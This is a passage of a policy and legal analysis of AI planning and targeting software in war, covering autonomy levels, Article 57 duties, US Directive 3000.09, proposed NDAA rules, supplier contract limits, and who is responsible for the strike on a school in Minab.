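The difficulty is writing down what the commander wants. "Keep the fighters safe and ready" could become "at least six at dawn" or "all twelve at dawn", which favour different plans. The limit of eight would also rule out the best plan on a night when West was fogged in. The mathematics doesn't solve this. An equaliser can turn a sound down to a fifth of its volume, but a fighter either lands at the civil airport or doesn't. Annett and Giordano are working on fuzzy logic, which allows for degrees between yes and no, but somebody would still have to choose the degrees. Their article reports no test,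 and it uses S(*f*) inconsistently, for the system's actual behaviour in the text and for its supervisory constraints in a caption.

Others are more hopeful about turning intent into instructions. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), which shares its title with Devitt's work, argues that a machine can form a working model of the objectives, constraints and intent, though not a human understanding of them. In its example scenario, a commander chooses among options for an uncrewed ground vehicle, each with its own risks of delay, exposure to the enemy and mechanical failure, and then leaves the vehicle to carry out the choice. NATO's Next Generation Targeting would feed the commander's intent, rules of engagement and legal thresholds into an automated system, with trials planned for June and September 2026. Gallitelli's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025)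 warns against relying too heavily on quantitative measures in war. That warning applies especially to intent, because software can follow only the parts of it that someone has specified.

In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano set out five levels, across which the person's task changes with the autonomy of the software.

| Level | What the software does | What the person does | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
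| 1. Assistive | Gathers data and makes recommendations | Decides directly | Check the output |
| 2. Advisory | Ranks options and shapes courses of action | Decides, with help from the software | Question its assumptions and logic |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks and adjusts them | Watches and can intervene | Scheduled reviews and set points for intervention |
| 4. Conditional | Selects and carries out actions within defined missions | Authorises the system in advance | Built-in ethical limits and clear accountability |
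| 5. High | Directs its own actions in complex settings | Sets strategy, away from the action | Testing before use, institutional control and limits in doctrine |

One proposal combines these levels with SYNTHComm and requires human approval at set escalation thresholds, outputs that people can understand, and logs for auditors. How much this slows decisions depends on the level. The main benefit is that people can concentrate on the decisions that need them most.

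The model gives little help when a decision is both dangerous and urgent. Under the model, humans are more involved when the risk is high, and the machine has more autonomy when time is short. Re-basing the fighters is both risky and urgent, so someone would have to decide in advance which rule applies. A force under pressure could also classify a decision as urgent to avoid a review. The model is presented without test results.

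Sorting decisions by type has a similar weakness. Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* proposes varying machine authority by function, level of headquarters and consequences. Machines would take on more of the work in planning and logistics sooner, while lethal or politically sensitive actions would require more human judgement. Moving twelve fighters could be classed as logistics, even though it determines whether the convoy has protection in the morning. Scale AI also sells planning software, so it benefits from a rule that opens planning to machines first.

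The fighters probably need parts of several of these designs. The commander's limits should be set in the software beforehand, since there is no time to negotiate over the civil airport. An early check should confirm the facts, because a final approval based on the wrong fuel figure is worth little. The commander should then make a single decision at the end, with the fallback plan available. A routine tanker schedule could have less oversight, while a strike near a school would justify a separate check of the target by someone using different sources.

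## What do law and policy require of the person who approves?

A commander who approves a machine-made plan of attack has the same legal duties as one who approves a human staff's plan. The law of armed conflict places those duties on people and makes no exception for advice from software. American policy has more detailed rules on autonomy, but they mainly concern weapons and do not cover most software that only makes recommendations.

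### What the law requires before an attack

The rule of distinction allows attacks on fighters and military objectives, but not on civilians or civilian objects such as homes and schools. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the commander expects civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Software can estimate that a strike on a radar will kill four civilians, but a person still has to judge whether four deaths are excessive compared with the advantage of destroying the radar.

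Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, turns these rules into steps for "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective
- take all feasible precautions, in choosing weapons and methods, to avoid or minimise civilian harm
- refrain from any attack that they expect to be disproportionate
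- cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive
- choose, among military objectives that offer a similar advantage, the one that endangers civilians least.

The second and last steps limit how a commander may choose between options. Take the earlier example of an enemy radar beside a clinic that is empty at night. If a night strike would achieve as much as a noon strike, a commander can't justify striking at noon by saying that the software ranked that option first on fuel use. If the software discarded the night strike before anyone saw it, the commander may never face the choice. But Article 57 also covers people who plan attacks, which presumably includes the officers who set the software's tasks and limits for the operation. The article is harder to apply to a programmer who wrote the objective function two years earlier,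 because that person wasn't planning any particular attack.

### Who is bound by treaty and who by custom

More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, including China, Russia, Ukraine and every NATO member except the United States and Turkey. None of the three main states in the 2026 war is a party. The United States and Iran signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign.

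Customary law, the rules that states generally follow because they regard them as law, still binds all three. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, both treat the duty to verify targets as customary. The Pentagon's law of war manual also requires feasible precautions, so a German and an American officer approving the same strike have largely the same duties, though from different sources.

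The Protocol presumes that a school is civilian if there is doubt about its use, and in 2023 the Pentagon revised its manual to require a similar presumption. The presumption doesn't help much when a database lists the school as a naval facility, because an officer who trusts the entry has no doubt. The duty to verify matters more in that case, since it applies even to an officer who feels certain.

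### Does a faster tool change what is feasible?

Several states, including Britain, declared when they ratified the Protocol that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, taking military and humanitarian considerations into account. Those circumstances include the information, time and technical means available. A commander therefore has to make every practicable check, but no more than that.

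Courts judge the decision from the commander's position at the time. In the 2003 *Galić* judgment, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the same circumstances would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information. Lawyers often call this the "reasonable commander" test. An honest mistake can pass it. In 1948, an American tribunal acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway because he had reason to believe that Soviet forces were pursuing him, although they were not. But under *Galić* the commander must also make reasonable use of the available information, so ignoring a warning that a record is ten years old would be hard to defend.

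Software can make more checks feasible by making each one faster. Suppose a staff has two hours to check 40 buildings, and each check means spending half an hour comparing old and new satellite images. Five analysts can check only 20. If software cuts each comparison to three minutes, one analyst can check all 40, and the staff can no longer cite a lack of time. After NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, a report for the same tribunal's prosecutor found that commanders must make sure their forces use the available technical means to identify targets properly. After the strike on Minab, Palantir reportedly added a tool for spotting inconsistent intelligence, so a force that now has that tool would need a good reason not to use it.

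Urgency can also leave less time to check. If an enemy launcher will fire in four minutes, a half-hour check is impossible and the law doesn't require it. Lack of time is a much weaker justification when the attacker sets the pace. If the staff in the example uses its software to propose 400 buildings instead of 40, the analyst can again check only a tenth of them in two hours. Article 57 doesn't limit how many targets a force may attack, but the duty to check applies to each one, and the staff could postpone attacking the other 360. The school in Minab had stood there for years, and Völkerrechtsblog notes that journalists identified it from public sources, which suggests that a check was feasible.

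The same article argues that commanders who use such software must also assess how reliable it is, because a human decision is no safeguard if an opaque or poorly tested system supplies the facts. Commanders can't audit a model before every strike, so in practice this duty would mean testing the software in advance. International courts don't appear to have ruled on any of this.

### What American policy covers

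The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Weapons that select and attack targets without further human action generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which can point out or rank possible targets but attack only those that a person has selected.

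Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive does not cover separate planning platforms that analyse intelligence, recommend targets or rank courses of action for a commander. A program that ranks 1,000 targets for a whole campaign therefore does not need to meet the directive's standards, although a missile that ranks targets for its operator may. They argue that officials have given such programs little scrutiny because of a presumption that the programs preserve human judgment.

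Rosen and Anderson-Samways would extend the directive to these systems. A named person in the chain of command would be accountable for each engagement that relies on AI recommendations. Operators would review each machine-generated target at every stage of targeting, the software would keep readable logs of its reasoning, and lawyers would review the software as a "means or method of warfare". The reviews at every stage would take the most staff time. If the process has five stages and each review takes ten minutes, reviewing 340 targets a day would take 36 eight-hour shifts, compared with eight shifts if each target were reviewed only once.

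The department's current strategy is to adopt AI faster. In a January 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out to make the armed forces "AI-first". One project in the memo would develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. In June, the president also directed the armed forces and national security agencies to speed up their use of AI (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*).

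The memo's effect on existing safeguards is less clear. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), the memo "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate human judgment. But in June, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) still described that standard as part of the directive, and the House was considering a bill to revise the directive. The standard therefore seems to have survived the memo. The letter's larger complaint is that federal law doesn't clearly require real human control of AI-enabled weapons. A directive binds Pentagon staff, but Pentagon leaders can rewrite it without asking Congress.

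Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that the legal and policy frameworks on civilian harm remain intact, but their resources have fallen drastically since early 2025. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* cites an anonymous official who said the administration wanted to close the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, but needed Congress to repeal the law that requires it. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, doubts that procedures designed for fighting insurgents would work at the pace and scale of a war with China. That is a reason to redesign the procedures for such a war, but the law on precautions would still apply.

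### The annual defence bill

Congress could close the gap in the directive through the National Defense Authorization Act, its annual defence policy bill. The Senate's armed services committee reported its version for fiscal year 2027 on 16 June 2026, and the House passed its own on 22 July. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December. The two summer versions show what each chamber wanted, but negotiators can keep, weaken or drop any provision. The bill becomes law only after both chambers pass it and the president signs it.

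Section 1524 of the House version would affect planning software the most. It would require the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 to cover AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about using force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that these systems include software for operational planning, developing targets, matching weapons to them and recommending attacks. The new policy would have to address human responsibility and intervention, training, testing, and records that auditors can trace.

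Bryan Clark, who co-wrote the CSBA study that proposed machine control, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". He thinks a conventional staff has checks and balances because it includes many people with different expertise, while it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached a decision. Bill Bender, a retired general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, also supports oversight by Congress, but he worries that lawmakers will be slow to loosen restrictions as the software improves.

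The House wording leaves some doubt about whether it covers plans that affect combat indirectly, such as tanker schedules. An official who wanted to avoid the new policy could argue that these are only logistics.

The Senate committee's version focuses on what the responsible person must be able to do. Section 1647 covers autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting, and would require designs that preserve "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". A commander or operator would have to be able to supervise, intervene in or stop the system's use of force, ensure that it complies with the law, and understand the operational context. Staff would also train to question, override or disengage the software, and failures would be recorded in a central repository.

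Just Security traces parts of this to six earlier Senate bills, some of which contain more specific tests. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would require a person to further review uncertain or anomalous outputs. Senator Adam Schiff's would require a designated commander to be accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, and would require systems to be tested in settings with a realistic number of civilians. Senator Elissa Slotkin's would ban autonomous lethal force without appropriate human judgment, and allow a waiver only if the system made no more errors than trained people doing a similar job. At the same error rate, a system would still make more errors than people if it handled more targets.

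None of the six bills specifies how much time or information a reviewer needs, or systematically requires an assessment of how an AI system might harm civilians. They also do not address the pace of a campaign, although Airwars counted 17,000 targets in 40 days of American and Israeli strikes on Iran, or about 425 a day. An officer with a training certificate and a working "stop" button could meet most of the Senate definition and still approve a strike on a school because the record was wrong.

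### Promises between states

NATO adopted six principles for military AI in its 2021 AI strategy: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They require clear human responsibility and some ability to understand and disengage a system. Members have promised to follow the principles, which set no minimum review time and no penalty for ignoring them.

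A declaration that the United States launched in 2023 addresses the approver's job more directly, though it isn't legally binding either. States that endorse it say they will train people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and guard against automation bias.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in 2023. The second, in Seoul in 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action" that calls for appropriate human involvement. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

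The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on AI in the military domain in December 2024. It affirms that international law applies throughout the life of military AI systems and asks the Secretary-General to collect states' views. Separate UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The campaign group Article 36 saw that convention's 2026 review conference as a chance to begin negotiating a treaty on these weapons. It also wants states to consider rules for targeting software, which such a treaty could fail to cover because a person still approves each attack.

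The ICRC has addressed decision support more directly than the other bodies. In a 2019 position paper, it argued that AI should assist human decision-makers without replacing them, and that decisions with serious consequences for people's lives should happen at human speed. That is close to asking that the person who approves a plan have enough time to check it. States pay attention to the ICRC's views on the law of war, but its recommendations don't bind them.

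| Source of the rule | Is it binding? | What it adds for the person who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I | Yes, on its parties | Verify, take precautions, and cancel if the target proves civilian |
| Customary law | Yes, on states generally | Much the same duties, for non-parties too |
| Directive 3000.09 | Within the Pentagon | Human judgment over weapons; little on separate planning software |
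| NATO principles | No | Clear responsibility and traceable systems |
| 2023 US-led declaration | No | Training on limits and automation bias |
| REAIM documents | No | Appropriate human involvement |
| General Assembly resolution | No | Confirms that existing law applies |
| ICRC recommendations | No | Software that supports human judgement, at human speed |

### Limits in the supplier's contract

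A supplier can also restrict what a military does with its software. Anthropic tried this in early 2026, when its model Claude was already part of the Maven system. The company wanted its contract to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, for which it considered current models too unreliable. The Pentagon wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use". It argued that the law and the government should decide what the armed forces may do, and that a private company should not be able to veto operations.

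The Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum in late February. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) connects it to a law that lets the government compel companies to serve national defence. On 27 February, the day before the attack on Iran, Hegseth directed that Anthropic be labelled a "supply chain risk". OpenAI soon signed a contract that allowed any lawful use. Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures that month. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation. Both rulings were interim and left the legality of the designation undecided.

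If one company refuses a use, the military can often buy a similar model from another. Just Security cites a sworn declaration from June in which the Pentagon's chief AI officer stated that a government version of xAI's Grok chatbot had contributed to Maven's work during the Iran war. That work helped deliver more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

Anthropic's proposed limits would not have stopped a strike like the one on Minab. They covered weapons that select and attack targets with no human involvement, but people approve the targets and plans that Maven recommends. To cover those recommendations, a contract would need different terms, such as a ban on recommending a target whose record is more than a year old unless someone has checked the record. The supplier would also need to know how the military used its model, but Anthropic's chief executive has said he didn't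 know whether Claude had helped to select targets in Iran.

Suppliers can also change their terms, as OpenAI did in January 2024 when it dropped the explicit ban on military use from its usage policy. Some politicians fear instead that a supplier's limits will get in the way during a fight. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) reports that Representative John McGuire worried that a model might refuse to support lethal action on moral grounds. Commanders need to know in advance what a planning tool will refuse to do, which is a reason to test for refusals and publish the limits to users, but it doesn't settle who should set those limits.

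Congress has started to consider its role in these contracts. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes an October proposal for new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. Lawmakers could learn more from the reports about how the military uses commercial models, but voluntary guidance would leave the military and the contractors to set the terms.

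### The September hearing and the case against new rules

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. It describes experts as divided over whether existing law is sufficient. The commission can draw attention to a problem but cannot pass legislation.

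Oliverio reported that witnesses told the commission human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. In Human Rights Watch's *Opening Statement to Oireachtas Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a speaker for the group and a Harvard law clinic had already urged Ireland's parliament to support a treaty to prohibit and regulate autonomous weapons. The group's June briefing, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), also covers Israel's use of automated digital tools. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would leave most of those tools, and Maven, unregulated.

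One can reasonably argue that existing law and command procedures are enough. Article 57 and its customary equivalent already cover anyone who approves an attack, whatever tool they use. American procedure already requires people to vet targets, lawyers to review them and a commander to approve them. On this view, Minab happened because people failed to follow good rules, and they would ignore a new rule about AI too. New rules could also delay software that spots civilians better than analysts do.

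A broad rule could also cover the wrong systems. Wood and colleagues argue that lawmakers should stop regulating "AI" as a single thing, because the risks of one system often don't apply to another. A program that schedules tankers and one that recommends targets may use similar mathematics, but a scheduling mistake usually wastes fuel, while a targeting mistake can kill people. Their argument supports narrow rules more than no rules.

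The existing duties are sound but very general. The duty to do "everything feasible" doesn't specify whether a tired officer must open a recent satellite image, and a commander in a hurry can persuade himself that there wasn't time. The procedures also have gaps that Congress or the Pentagon could close without a treaty. For example, the U.S. military's formal check of the intelligence behind a target is reportedly optional. Either could require it whenever the target's record is old, whether a person or a program proposed the target.

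## Who answers when an approved plan causes harm?

Under military doctrine, the commander who approves a plan answers for its results, whoever or whatever drafted it. The commander must therefore explain the outcome to superiors, but the doctrine doesn't determine who deserves blame or punishment, or who should compensate the victims. Those questions depend largely on what each person knew and could have changed.

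### The people behind one plan

Most of the people who shape a machine-made plan do so before the commander sees it.

| Contributor | What they could know | What they could control |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | The purpose, the accepted risks and the staff's warnings, but rarely how the software scored the plans | Whether to act, how fast, and how much checking to demand |
| Reviewing officer | What the screen shows, and whatever there is time to look up | Questions and objections, sometimes a veto |
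| Keeper of the data | How old each record is, and reports of changes | Corrections and warnings |
| Whoever set the objective and constraints | What the software rewards and ignores | Weights, limits, and so which plans the software discards |
| Developer | Test results and known flaws, but not the particular mission | How the software works and what it displays |
| Buyer | The supplier's tests and the conditions of use | Requirements, acceptance, training and withdrawal from service |
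| State | The pattern of errors across many operations | Staffing, the pace of a war, investigations and compensation |

Blame is easiest to assign when one person knew about a danger and could have removed it. Planning software tends to divide that knowledge and control between different people. For example, a programmer may know that a tool ignores cloud cover, while the officer who uses it to pick a weapon on a cloudy day does not.

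### What a prosecutor has to prove

Suppose three officers each approve a strike on a building that has become a school since its record was last updated. The first knows it is a school and acts with intent. The second sees a warning that the record may be wrong but dismisses it to save time, which is reckless. The third never looks at the record's date, which is negligent. The same children die in each case, but a criminal court would treat the three officers very differently.

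The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), generally requires intent and knowledge, so the only officer it clearly covers is the one who knew. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, cites a broader standard from the Yugoslavia tribunal's *Galić* judgment, under which someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts "wilfully". The U.S. military usually takes "wilfully" to mean deliberately. The officer who dismissed the warning might therefore be a war criminal under the tribunal's standard but not under the American one.

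The negligent officer has probably broken the duty to take precautions, but that alone is rarely a war crime. Gabor Rona, a law professor who worked on the document that defines the ICC's crimes, writes in *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) that the drafters left out failures of precaution because they thought the standards were too vague to justify criminal punishment.

Recklessness requires awareness of a risk, so a display that hides the age of a record may make a strike more dangerous and also protect the officer who approved it from prosecution. This gives commanders an incentive not to ask for the date, because asking increases their legal risk unless the military also punishes people for failing to ask.

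### Why software is not a subordinate

Commanders can also be criminally responsible for what their subordinates do. Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes a military commander liable if forces under their effective control committed a crime and the commander knew or should have known about it but failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it or bring the offenders to justice.

*When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's analysis of the Minab strike, states that the commander must have known or consciously disregarded clear information. Article 28 applies that stricter test to civilian superiors, but for military commanders "should have known" is enough. A general is therefore easier to convict than a defence secretary on the same facts.

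Planning software doesn't fit this doctrine because it can't commit a crime for the commander to answer for. It has no intent, and nobody can punish it or hand it over for trial. A commander who knows that a program proposes unlawful strikes and keeps using it may still be guilty, but the guilt would come from their own decision to approve such a strike.

Command responsibility still covers the people who use the software. If analysts recklessly approve targets after 20 seconds each and their commander knows it, the commander may be liable for their crimes. But if software replaces those analysts, there is no longer a subordinate whose crime could make the commander liable.

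### Discipline inside the armed forces

An officer who never looked at the date could be prosecuted for dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law for American service members. A prosecutor must show that the officer had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it, but doesn't have to prove that the officer meant to hit a school.

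The article generally applies only to military personnel, so it does not cover civilian intelligence analysts or most programmers. It also requires a specific duty, so failing to check what the software was set to minimise is hard to punish if no order or regulation makes anyone responsible for checking it.

Reprimands, dismissals and removal from command require less proof than a criminal conviction. After the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. The military took administrative action against 16 people over the 2015 strike on a hospital in Afghanistan, but prosecuted none of them. Kumar, who works for Human Rights Watch, finds that the Pentagon has disciplined people for only a few such strikes.

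### Claims against the state or the supplier

A claim against a state can succeed even if no individual is guilty. International law attributes the conduct of armed forces to their state, whether the fault began with an officer, a database or a program. The claimant still has to show that the state broke a rule. If it did, the state owes reparation, which can include compensation or an apology.

Finding a court is harder, because the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. In 2018, the United States announced that it was leaving a 1955 treaty with Iran that had given the court jurisdiction over earlier disputes. Claims between states still sometimes end in payment. Iran took the United States to the court over the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million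 without admitting liability.

Victims can sue the US government for many kinds of negligence under the Federal Tort Claims Act, but the act excludes combat activities in wartime and injuries that occur abroad. The Vincennes families sued both the government and companies that had helped build Aegis, the ship's combat system, but a federal appeals court rejected all their claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). The case is a close precedent for decision support software because people used information from Aegis to decide to fire.

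Suppliers have a further defence from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), in which the family of a Marine helicopter co-pilot sued over an escape hatch. The Supreme Court held that a supplier is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if it meets three conditions:

- the government approved reasonably precise specifications
- the equipment conformed to them
- the supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't.

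For planning software, much would depend on who chose the objective function. The supplier has a strong defence if Pentagon officials examined and approved the weights, and a weaker one if a programmer chose them and no official reviewed them. The defence is also harder to apply to a program that changes every few weeks, because the version that produced the fatal plan may differ from the one officials approved.

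Depending on the terms of its contract, the government can demand repairs or withhold payment. That may improve the software, but the victims aren't parties to the contract and usually gain nothing from it.

### Does machine planning leave nobody to blame?

Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. If a weapon chooses its own targets, he argued, it would be unfair to blame its programmers if they had warned that it would sometimes choose badly. It would also be unfair to blame the commander, whose order to deploy it did not determine whom it attacked. Punishing the machine would make no sense because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

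This is the best-known argument for a responsibility gap, a situation in which harm is done but no one fairly meets the conditions for blame. The argument is much weaker for software that only proposes plans, because the commander's approval determines what the force attacks. The problem partly returns when the commander has no way to tell a good plan from a bad one. For example, a commander who picks from three plans in ten seconds decides whether the force acts but has little say over what it does.

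Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes the opposite danger in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame when a complex system fails, which protects the system and its makers. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control room light showed that a valve had received the signal to close, but the valve had stuck open. Much of the early blame went to the operators.

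An officer who approves machine-made plans could easily end up in that position. Völkerrechtsblog similarly argues that explaining Minab as "human error" draws attention to the final decision and away from the systems that shaped it. Blaming the software can mislead in the same way. Erfan (2026) is headlined *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, but the article also lists outdated intelligence and staffing cuts. Either explanation can distract from the officials who cut the staff and set the pace. But Elish's argument doesn't excuse every reviewer. An officer who had time to check and ignored a warning deserves some of the blame.

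In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for people to have real control. The first, "tracking", requires the whole system of people and machines to respond to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of those who design and use it. The second, "tracing", requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand both what the system can do and their own responsibility for its effects.

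Their test works well on software that proposes plans because it examines more than whether someone approved the plan. A scheduler that counts only fuel fails the tracking condition if its users also care about rescuing pilots, even if an officer approves every schedule. An approver who has never learned what the program ignores doesn't satisfy the tracing condition. But both conditions can be met to different degrees, and the theory doesn't specify how much understanding is enough for a court or a commander to act on.

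A simpler reply is that the commander who chose to rely on the tool remains responsible. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens propose that a sufficiently senior person could accept responsibility in advance for what an autonomous weapon does. When software only suggests plans, a commander who approves one already comes close to accepting responsibility in this way.

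This reply is persuasive when the commander had a choice. A commander who chooses to plan a strike with an untested program can be blamed for that choice, whatever the program then proposes. The reply is less persuasive when superiors required the program and removed the staff who could have planned without it. Someone who accepts responsibility in advance can fairly be expected to explain a disaster, resign over it or arrange compensation, but accepting it doesn't make them guilty of a crime they could not have foreseen.

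### Minab, route by route

The strike on the school in Minab probably broke the law of war. Rona thinks it "almost certainly" violated the duty to take precautions, and Human Rights Watch drew the same conclusion from the use of outdated intelligence. There is less agreement on whether the strike broke the rule of distinction. Rona doubts that officers who honestly mistook the building for part of the base broke that rule. *When Intelligence Fails* considers the strike a violation on its face because the building was a school, though it notes that the United States accepts a reasonable, good-faith mistake as a defence.

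More than 100 experts in international law wrote in April that the strike likely violated the law and could be a war crime if those responsible were reckless. A reply in Just Security objected that a mistake is unlawful only if it was unreasonable, and that nobody could judge this without a fuller investigation. That objection was fair when the public had only a preliminary finding, but it became weaker in July, when CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings about out-of-date intelligence.

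If the strike was unlawful, the United States owes reparation. Just Security's *On Ambassador Waltz's Defense of Potential Law of War Violations* confirms that the country is responsible for its forces' violations. A claim against the state has the fewest problems of proof, but Iran has no obvious court that could order payment. A negotiated settlement like the one in 1996 seems more likely, though presumably only after the fighting ends.

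The war crimes case is harder. In September, AP reported that the UN fact-finding mission had found "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed a war crime in Minab, a much lower standard than a conviction requires. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission's conclusion that the United States acted wilfully, "with the requisite mental element of recklessness". Anzalone also writes that the United States "intentionally targeted a school building". That wording is easy to misread, because the mission did not find that anyone who launched the missiles knew the building was a school.

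The UN fact-finding mission called the crime an indiscriminate attack. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) rejects the mission's reasoning, and in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona also thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case. One difficulty is that an indiscriminate attack usually has no specific military target, while these missiles hit the building officers had chosen. The mission's supporters could answer that aiming carefully at a building without checking what it is shows much the same indifference to who is inside. The finding is also against a country, and a prosecutor would need to identify a particular person who knew of the risk.

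The warnings that CNN reported are the best public evidence of such knowledge. *When Intelligence Fails*, published before CNN's report, described command responsibility as unlikely to apply without evidence that someone had specifically warned commanders about the misclassified building. The reported warnings were about old records in general, so they don't fully meet that description.

Harm can be very likely even when the warning is only general. Suppose, for illustration, that a list contains 200 old records, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of describing a building that is now civilian. An officer who approves one of those strikes takes a 1 per cent risk of hitting a civilian building, while whoever approves the whole list takes an 87 per cent risk of at least one such mistake (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). The person who decided to skip the checks may therefore be more reckless than anyone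 who handled the school's own file. But criminal trials usually concern a particular attack, so a defence lawyer would argue that the risk was only 1 per cent.

In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the legal researcher Marta Bo argues that gross failures to verify a target can themselves be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. Bo thinks it would be hard to argue that the people who chose the target did not at least accept the risk. This seems right for someone who saw how old the record was, but less so for an officer whose screen didn't show its age. Bo also notes that planners can select the data such platforms use and set the platforms to flag old records. If somebody set up Maven badly in this respect, that would itself be a failure of precaution, well before anyone approved the strike.

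*When Intelligence Fails* raises a separate question about the later missiles. If officers knew what the first had hit, or had programmed the others to follow without another check of the target, they may have failed to take constant care to spare civilians. In the article's account, the principal had time between strikes to move pupils to a prayer room. But the father who spoke to The Washington Post remembered all the blasts coming within about ten seconds, which would have left no time to reconsider.

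Even a strong case would need a court with jurisdiction, and the ICC currently has none because neither Iran nor the United States is a member. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction by a special declaration, but this would expose Iranian officials to prosecution too. Other countries could try American suspects who travel there, if their laws allow it.

For a prosecution in the United States, Rona relies on the War Crimes Act, which incorporates a 1907 rule that attackers must take "all necessary steps" to spare certain buildings. Schools aren't among them, so Rona has to treat this school as a building devoted to religion, art, science or charity. *When Intelligence Fails* reads the act more narrowly and stresses its exceptions for collateral damage and lawful attacks. Rona expects no prosecution under the present administration. But the act allows the death penalty when a victim dies,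 so there is no time limit on prosecution, and a later administration could bring charges.

Rona also thinks the people who made the policies are at greater legal risk than those who fired the missiles, because a subordinate would be guilty only if they knew their orders were unlawful or if the orders were obviously unlawful. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has spoken of "maximum lethality" and "stupid rules of engagement". Prosecutors would have to show that such remarks led to a change in procedure, and that the change led to the strike on the school. Kumar sees the cuts to civilian protection staff as possible evidence of systematic recklessness. The cuts are better evidence than the remarks because they removed people who might have checked the site.

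*When Intelligence Fails* considers dereliction of duty the more realistic charge, and it probably is. People repeatedly revalidated the building as a target, and each revalidation should have left a record of who did it and when. But courts-martial generally can't try offences more than five years old, so any dereliction from 2019, when an analyst's note failed to reach the target database, is probably too old to prosecute, though later failures may not be.

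The main obstacle to discipline is that the military has not published what it knows. An official said the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit (AP report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings from the probe of the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026). According to Kumar, this kind of inquiry establishes facts and makes recommendations, which does not satisfy the duty to prosecute crimes and compensate victims.

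A lawsuit by the families against Palantir would probably fail under *Koohi*, which involved a similar system and the same kind of victims. Palantir could also argue that the government supplied the wrong record.

### A tanker plan that leaves a fighter without fuel

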